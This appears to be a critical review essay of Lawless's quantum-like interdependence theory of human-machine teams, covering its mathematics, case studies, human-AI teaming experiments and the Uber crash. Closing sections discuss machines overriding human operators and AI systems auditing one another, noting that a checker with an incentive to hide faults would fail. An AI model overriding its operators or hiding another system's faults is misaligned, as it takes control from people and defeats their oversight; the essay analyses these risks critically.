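Another version represents two groups by matrices, A and B. If the groups agree, AB − BA = 0, and if they disagree, AB − BA = iC, where C is the distance between their views. Lawless and Sofge wrongly write that the first case holds when the matrices have the same eigenvalue, a number that represents a possible result of a measurement. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1) has the same eigenvalues, 1 and −1, as the one with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), but their product depends on the order of multiplication. The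 first case requires the matrices to share a full set of eigenvectors, the states that go with those values. Lawless and his co-authors gave essentially the right condition in 2023, but the wrong one appears again in his 2026 paper.

### Nash equilibria and limit cycles

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Lawless and Sofge use the term for an "institutionalized conflict center", apparently something like a court or a legislature, where opposed sides compete in front of neutrals. Lawless (2022) defined it differently in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, as a situation in which neither side wins or both do. Neither is the standard meaning, because a game that one player is bound to win can have a Nash equilibrium, and a debate in which people keep changing sides is not in equilibrium. Results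 about Nash equilibria therefore don't show whether public debate is beneficial.

The evidence that neutrals move back and forth is a graph of average poll support for Democrats and Republicans in the coming congressional elections, from October 31, 2013 to January 6, 2014. Lawless and Sofge identify three "limit cycles of decreasing magnitude" in it, lasting 22, 8 and 5 days.

A limit cycle is a repeating pattern of constant size and period, like a steady heartbeat, to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Swings that shrink and speed up do not fit that definition, and random differences between polls could easily produce three swings in two months. The averages also cannot show whether any neutrals changed sides, since different people answering the polls could produce the same totals.

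### The entropy version

Lawless has since restated the theory in terms of entropy. He draws on the term's meaning in physics, where it reflects how much of a system's energy is unavailable for useful work, and in information theory, where it measures uncertainty about which state a system is in. A team that spends its energy on holding itself together has less left for its task, so a good team has low entropy in its structure and can produce maximum entropy in its output. Lawless and colleagues compare it to a hurricane, which is most powerful when its structure is tightest around the smallest eye. A couple going through a divorce is the opposite case, with high entropy in its structure.

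In his 2022 paper, Lawless wrote the tradeoff as C ≈ ΔSEP·ΔMEP, where C is a constant, SEP is the entropy production of the structure and MEP is the maximum entropy production of the output. This equation does not express the reasonable idea of a limited energy budget, because Δ stands for the *uncertainty* in each quantity, not its amount. In the 2023 version, the best team has zero uncertainty in its structure and infinite uncertainty in its output. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody could predict how many cars the best car factory will make. The definition of MEP also changed, from a team's maximum productivity in 2023 to "amplified uncertainty" in 2026.

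Lawless also uses entropy to express the saying that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts:

S(A,B) ≤ S(A) + S(B)

This inequality holds for any two things, whether or not they form a good team. Suppose Alice and Bob are each equally likely to cook or to serve, so the uncertainty about each is one bit. If they choose independently, there are four possible combinations, or two bits. If they always take different jobs, there are only two combinations, or one bit. Coordination lowers their joint entropy without any quantum effect, and joint entropy does not measure the quality of the food. A whole with less entropy than one of its parts would indicate entanglement, as in the non-factorable state, which has zero entropy although each agent alone has one bit.

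For failing teams, Lawless reversed the inequality, so that the whole has more entropy than the sum of its parts. That is impossible for both the ordinary entropy of information theory and its quantum counterpart. Quarrels can waste a team's energy, but "entropy" must then mean something different, and Lawless would have to define it and explain how to measure it.

### Can language models capture interdependence?

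In their 2025 editorial, Lawless and Moskowitz argued that language models cannot recreate the social interactions in their data. They had made a similar argument in *Human-Machine Teams* (2024). They reasoned that if a quantum state is a tensor product of two others, those two are not entangled, and that machine learning programs can therefore handle only separate parts, because they compute with tensors.

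This confuses a tensor with a tensor product. In machine learning, a tensor is an array of numbers, which need not come from multiplying separate parts. The array with rows (1/√2, 0) and (0, 1/√2) is a tensor. Its entries are the coefficients of Lawless and Sofge's non-factorable state, so a program that computes with tensors can represent that state.

Their other argument is that the models learn from independent and identically distributed data. Developers do often treat documents as independent samples, but the words within a document are not independent. A typical language model predicts each word from all the words before it:

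P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Any joint probability can be written in this form. If the document is a conversation, the formula includes how each person's reply depends on what the other has said. We would need experiments to find out how well a particular model has learned such patterns.

Lawless and Moskowitz make a stronger point when they note that people also communicate without words. A transcript of a surgical operation leaves out most of what the surgeons do with their hands. But that is a limit of text, and tensors can also represent video and movement. They cite a figure that words make up only 7% of communication, but it comes from experiments on how listeners judge a speaker's feelings and does not apply to communication in general.

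If violating Bell's inequalities is the test of interdependence, language models appear to pass it. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Sozzo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini significantly violated the inequalities in tests on combining concepts. A single model deals with both concepts, and one can influence its choice about the other, so the violations do not mean that the models contain anything like entangled particles. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that such models can handle only separable parts.

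Lawless has kept developing the theory. He presented it at the 2025 AAAI symposium, in *Interdependent Human-Machine Teams* (2025). An April 2026 review is titled *“Squeezing” Quantum-like Interdependence Outweighs AI Risks, Cognitive Science Limits*.

### What "not decomposable" means

Lawless and his co-authors often cite the statement in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) that a team's performance is "not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". They interpret it as a finding that teammates' contributions are hidden, much as entanglement hides the separate states of particles. They wrote that the Academies had cited no evidence for the statement, but still counted it among the first direct evidence from outsiders for their theory.

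The sentence is part of the report's description of what a team is. In the next sentence, the National Academies write that this description "emphasizes the interdependence of team members" and cite two earlier works. They then discuss studies of military teams in training, in which the most successful teams communicated clearly, helped one another and took on additional tasks when needed. They do not conclude that researchers cannot study how a team works. A team's workings need not be hidden just because its result is more than the sum of individual results.

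Quandt (2023), in *‘Human-AI Teaming’*, a selective review of the report, is more sympathetic to Lawless's approach and argues that the Academies' observation supports developing a mathematical, behavioral and physical model of human-machine teams. The observation may well be a reason to look for such a model, but it does not favor a quantum-like one.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues took a more practical approach in *Coactive Design* (2014). Bradshaw, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was on the program committee of the 2014 symposium. The paper describes interdependence as the relationships that people and machines rely on in joint work. Some are required because one party cannot do the task without the other, while others are optional because help would only make the work faster or more reliable.

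Designers can list these relationships in a table. They divide a task into subtasks, write down the abilities each requires, and note who could do it alone, who would need help and who could give it. Suppose a robot has to turn a valve but sometimes mistakes a pipe for the valve. An operator watching through a camera can recognize the valve but cannot reach it. The designers can see from the table that the robot must show the operator what it is about to grip, and that the operator needs a way to correct the robot. More generally, each party has to be able to observe, predict and direct what the other does.

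The turned valve is a joint result, but the designers can still explain what the robot and the operator each contributed. Their method helps less with ill-defined problems, where nobody can list the tasks in advance. Lawless and Sofge proposed their three teams for such problems, but their proposal gives an engineer much less to build from.

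## Do interdependent teams perform better, and what did the editors conclude about autonomous machines?

Lawless's studies do not show that interdependent teams perform better, because none of them measured interdependence directly. Recent experiments on people working with AI are better evidence. They show that a team can outperform a person working alone and still do worse than its best member. Lawless concluded in 2019 that autonomous machines should be able to take control from people who are about to cause an accident. His more recent statements about what AI cannot do have weaker support.

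### Pilots, oil firms and armies

In *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, Lawless (2019) brought together about two decades of his findings. The oldest concerns US Air Force pilots of single-seat fighters. In *Virtual knowledge*, Lawless, Castelão and Ballas (2000) found that the amount of training in combat maneuvers predicted which pilots won in air combat, but scores on a written exam did not. The Air Force educators who had paid for the study disliked this result and repeated the study with questions that favored classroom education, but the exam scores still did not predict who won. In a 2001 summary, *The quantum of social action and the function of emotion in decision-making*, Lawless added that pilots who wasted more energy in combat were less successful.

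Neither summary gives the number of pilots or the effect size, or makes clear whether the fights were real or simulated. Lawless takes the result as evidence of a tradeoff between acting and observing, but practice predictably improves a physical skill more than reading about it does. If the pilots had all passed the same selection, their exam scores may also have been too similar to predict much. The study also has little to do with teams, because each pilot flew alone.

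Lawless next studied team size. He predicted that redundancy, or having more members than a task needs, would reduce interdependence and make a team perform worse. In *The Physics of Teams* (2017), he compared Exxon, which had 15.5 employees per thousand barrels of oil a day, with the Chinese company Sinopec, which had 124.6, about eight times as many. He also found that oil firms had fewer workers per unit of oil in countries with more economic freedom.

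Sinopec is state-owned, and a government may want it to provide jobs as well as oil. Lawless himself suggests that authoritarian governments may overstaff as a political payoff to keep the peace. In that case politics, rather than interdependence, would explain the extra workers. Sinopec also runs tens of thousands of filling stations, so its staffing partly reflects work other than producing oil. The comparison is also logically flawed because it measures redundancy as workers per barrel and performance as barrels per worker, so a firm with more redundancy must perform worse by definition.

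Lawless first compared 12 countries and found that those with more economic freedom had smaller militaries relative to GDP (r = −0.78). But free countries tend to be rich, and a larger GDP lowers this ratio even if the number of soldiers stays the same.

Lawless's main comparison covered 22 countries. He divided each country's rank in military power by its population in billions and its GDP per person in thousands of dollars. For China, which ranked third, this is 3/1.374/8.1, or 0.27 (the paper gives 0.37). The score does not measure redundancy, because it makes a weaker military look more overstaffed. If two countries are equally rich and populous, the one ranked 20th scores ten times as high as the one ranked 2nd. A poorer country also scores higher than a richer one with the same rank and population. In 2019 Lawless said the finding was about the number of military personnel, but that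 number is not part of the calculation.

He then turned the scores into shares of the total for all the countries and calculated two quantities for each country:

D₁ = f · ln(f/m)  and  D₂ = c · ln(c/m)

Here f is the country's share of the freedom scores, c its share of the corruption scores and m its share of the military scores. D₁ and D₂ were very closely related (R² = 0.926), which Lawless considered strong support for his theory. But both include m. If all 22 countries had identical scores for freedom and for corruption, D₁ and D₂ would vary only with m, and R² would be exactly 1. The high R² is therefore not evidence that freedom or corruption affects an army's size.

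A count of workers in an ordinary year also can't show how a team copes when conditions change. Lawless's example of redundancy is a baseball team with more than nine players on the field. But baseball teams also keep substitutes and relief pitchers, who sit out most of a game and are needed when someone gets hurt or tired. To find out whether redundancy harms robust intelligence, researchers would have to compare how teams with and without spare members recover from a surprise. Lawless does allow for larger teams in some cases, reasoning in *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams* that a team already working at its best can raise its output only by adding a member.

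### The waste tanks

The longest case study in the 2019 paper concerns tanks of high-level radioactive waste at the Department of Energy's Savannah River Site in South Carolina. By Lawless's account, a citizens' advisory board first recommended closing tanks in 1996, and the department closed two in 1997. A lawsuit then stopped the closures until a law for fiscal year 2005 allowed them to resume and gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limited oversight. For almost seven years the department proposed plans, the commission asked for more information, and nobody closed a tank. In November 2011, state regulators complained at a public meeting that the department would miss a legal deadline. The citizens' board recommended closing two tanks immediately, both agencies quickly agreed, and the department closed them.

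Lawless models the dispute as an electrical circuit in which the audience provides the resistance, R. With the other quantities set to 1, the circuit's behavior depends on the solutions of this equation:

f² + Rf + 1 = 0

With no audience (R = 0), the circuit oscillates forever, like the two agencies. Lawless uses R = 2 for a compromise and R = 3 for an audience that picks a side. With R = 3, the solutions are about −0.4 and −2.6, and he uses −2.6 for the quick decision of 2011. But the circuit's behavior combines both solutions, and the −0.4 part decays slowly, so the circuit takes longer to settle with R = 3 than with R = 2. This is the opposite of what Lawless wants to explain. He also chose these values of R without measuring anything.

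The board had supported closing tanks since 1996, so it was not neutral either, and the case does not fit his proposal that neutrals should decide between two opposed teams. The deadline and the state's complaint may have mattered as much as the board's recommendation.

Lawless's comparison of Savannah River with the department's Hanford site in Washington State is more useful. Hanford's citizens' board seeks consensus, while Savannah River's decides by majority vote. By 2019 Savannah River had closed eight tanks and filled 4,200 canisters with waste turned into glass, and Hanford had done neither. Outside evaluators reported personal attacks at Hanford's meetings and camaraderie at Savannah River's. In Japan, researchers divided students into consensus and majority-rule groups to discuss where to put a waste repository. The majority-rule groups were more inclined to act.

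With only two sites, nobody can separate the effect of the voting rule from the effects of other differences between them, such as the waste, the contractors and the state regulators. The boards also only advise the department. The student workshops are closer to a test of the rule, but a group that prefers action does not necessarily make better decisions.

### When does a team beat its best member?

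Lawless and his co-editors often cite Jonathon Cummings, who studies how scientists collaborate. In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022), Lawless reported Cummings's finding that the worst-performing science teams were interdisciplinary, and inferred that their members fitted together poorly. That may be the reason, but such teams may also choose harder problems. The finding is hard to reconcile with a simple link between interdependence and performance, since people from different fields probably rely on one another's knowledge more than people from the same field do.

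Randomized experiments avoid many of these difficulties. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes one in which 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble each spent a day between May and July 2024 developing product ideas for their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who did not know who had used AI then rated the solutions.

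| Group | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) | Solutions in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

Without AI, pairs did better than individuals, which is good evidence for teamwork. But one person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, and giving that person a colleague hardly changed the average. Pairs with AI produced the most top solutions, though their lead over individuals with AI could be due to chance (p = 0.061). Pairs without AI were the best judges of their own work, picking their best idea out of five about half the time, compared with 37% for people using AI.

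The experiment had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether people improved on what the AI would have produced alone. This matters because AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many of the solutions.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) reviewed 420 papers on generative AI and found that people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

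The same researchers had found a similar pattern in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that humans and AI together beat the better partner by 0.46 when that partner was the human, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. The people were poor at deciding when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

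These results are better evidence than Lawless's own data on armies for his claim that an extra member can make a team worse. But the problem in the example was miscalibrated trust rather than overstaffing, so they do not support his explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits Lawless's emphasis on distinct roles. They caution that the experiments also differed in other ways, so the division of labor may not be the cause.

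### The Uber crash

Lawless's main example of a bad human-machine team is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. In his 2019 account, the car detected her 6 seconds before impact and applied its brakes 1.3 seconds before, but Uber's engineers had disconnected them to improve the ride. The operator saw her 1 second before impact and braked 1 second after.

The final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, differs in some important details. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent, but it then delayed braking for one second, as Uber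 had designed it to do. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking. The operator could still have used the brake pedal, but she had been looking at her phone.

Lawless concludes that the car was a poor teammate because it did not alert the operator to what it had detected. Five seconds would have been enough for her to look up and brake. In 2022 Lawless turned this into a general requirement that machines alert their human partners to any change in context that affects the team.

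This advice is sensible but hard to follow. For most of those five seconds, the software had not identified a person in danger, so the car could only have warned the operator about an uncertain object ahead. If it had warned her about every uncertain object, she might have learned to ignore the warnings. By Lawless's figures, Uber struggled to get its cars to average 13 miles between human interventions, while its competitor Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600.

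A simpler explanation, which needs no theory of interdependence, is that Uber disabled automatic emergency braking and relied instead on an operator who had little to do. The braking might have prevented the crash, or made it less severe, without any communication between car and operator. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Lawless writes, incorrectly, that the NTSB blamed the company for disconnecting the brakes.

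Lawless also presents the investigation as a success for adversarial debate, because the police chief first blamed the pedestrian and suspicion then turned to the software. But the NTSB reached its findings by examining the evidence, not by letting two teams compete for the support of neutrals. Inside the car there was no time for debate, which Lawless partly allows for by recommending that teams debate their alternatives only "if time permits".

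### Should machines override people?

The editors' 2017 book on autonomy and AI has the subtitle *A Threat or Savior?*, and much of it is about using AI to reduce human error. In their introduction, the editors cite the 2015 Germanwings crash, which a co-pilot caused deliberately, and a US submarine's 2001 collision with a Japanese fishing vessel. They also cite work on how human error helps cyberattacks succeed, and an article arguing that experts do not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Some contributors wrote about the difficulty of verifying autonomous systems, a problem engineers would have to solve before giving a machine authority over its operator. Others compared today's machines with autism, or studied how the way people handle information leads to errors.

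Two years later, Lawless used the same two accidents to argue that machines should sometimes take over. The Germanwings plane could have put itself into a safe flying mode until people on the ground took control, which would have saved all 150 people aboard. The submarine might have saved nine lives by cross-checking its captain's decision to show visitors a rapid ascent. Lawless's research team bet that within five years an autonomous machine would prevent an accident by taking control from a misbehaving operator.

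Simpler machines had already done something similar. Since 2014, some US F-16 fighters have had a system that pulls the plane up when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. It has saved several pilots, including one who had lost consciousness. Whether this counts depends on what the team meant by "autonomous" and "misbehaving", because the F-16 system follows fixed rules and an unconscious pilot is not misbehaving.

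Letting a machine override a person is harder to defend when the machine may be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and 346 people died. Lawless mentions these crashes as a product of single-minded decisions, but they also show the danger of machines that overrule people.

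False alarms would be a problem even for a very reliable system, because dangerous pilots are rare. Suppose one flight in ten million has a pilot who intends to crash, and the system wrongly takes over on one flight in a million. In ten million flights, it would stop one dangerous pilot and overrule about ten good ones. People might accept this if the system only flew level and called for help, as Lawless proposed for the Germanwings plane, but they would be less likely to accept a system that could put the plane into a dive.

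Lawless would keep machines in check by setting them against opponents with different aims, as the US Constitution does with political factions. He also mentions a proposal to hold the human authorities in charge of a machine responsible for it. In 2022 he described a milder power than taking control, saying that a machine that notices strong emotion, or a complacent or malicious teammate, should be able to express its reservations about what the team is doing.

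### What Lawless says AI cannot do

In 2019 Lawless repeated the *New York Times* editorial board's concern that enemies might hack or seize control of military AI. In January 2026, in *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams*, he discussed the idea that generative AI itself threatens human existence. He expects free markets and interdependent teams to prevail over it. In his view, AI research lacks a mathematical model of interdependence, and generative AI "as presently constituted" cannot surpass interdependence as a source of agency. He also considers generative AI discredited by its hallucinations and by a report that 95% of companies may be getting no value from it.

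None of this is a good reason to dismiss the risk. A system that sometimes makes things up can still be very capable, and a company may fail to profit from AI because it uses the technology badly. Markets can also reward a company for taking risks with other people's lives. An AI system could cause harm without outperforming the best teams if the people supervising it missed what it was doing, as Uber's operator did.

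The claim about interdependence is also hard to reconcile with what AI agents were doing by late 2026. Vaccaro and colleagues used them for almost all of their review. The agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, assessed 2,403 papers in full and extracted the results of the 420 that qualified. An agent from a different family of models audited samples of the work. Each stage depended on the one before, so the agents were interdependent in the ordinary sense, although nobody had given them a mathematical model of interdependence. Lawless could reply that people had designed the division of labor, whereas the best teams organize themselves. Researchers could test that narrower claim by letting a group of agents divide up a task themselves.

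Lawless's ideas are more useful on deception. In 2001 Lawless argued that partners who cooperate reveal less to outsiders, which makes deception easier, while competitors reveal more. One could apply this to AI by having one system look for faults in another's work. The method would fail if the checking system could not recognize the faults or had an incentive to hide them. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that even models from different families may make similar errors, and an auditor will miss any errors it shares with the system it checks.
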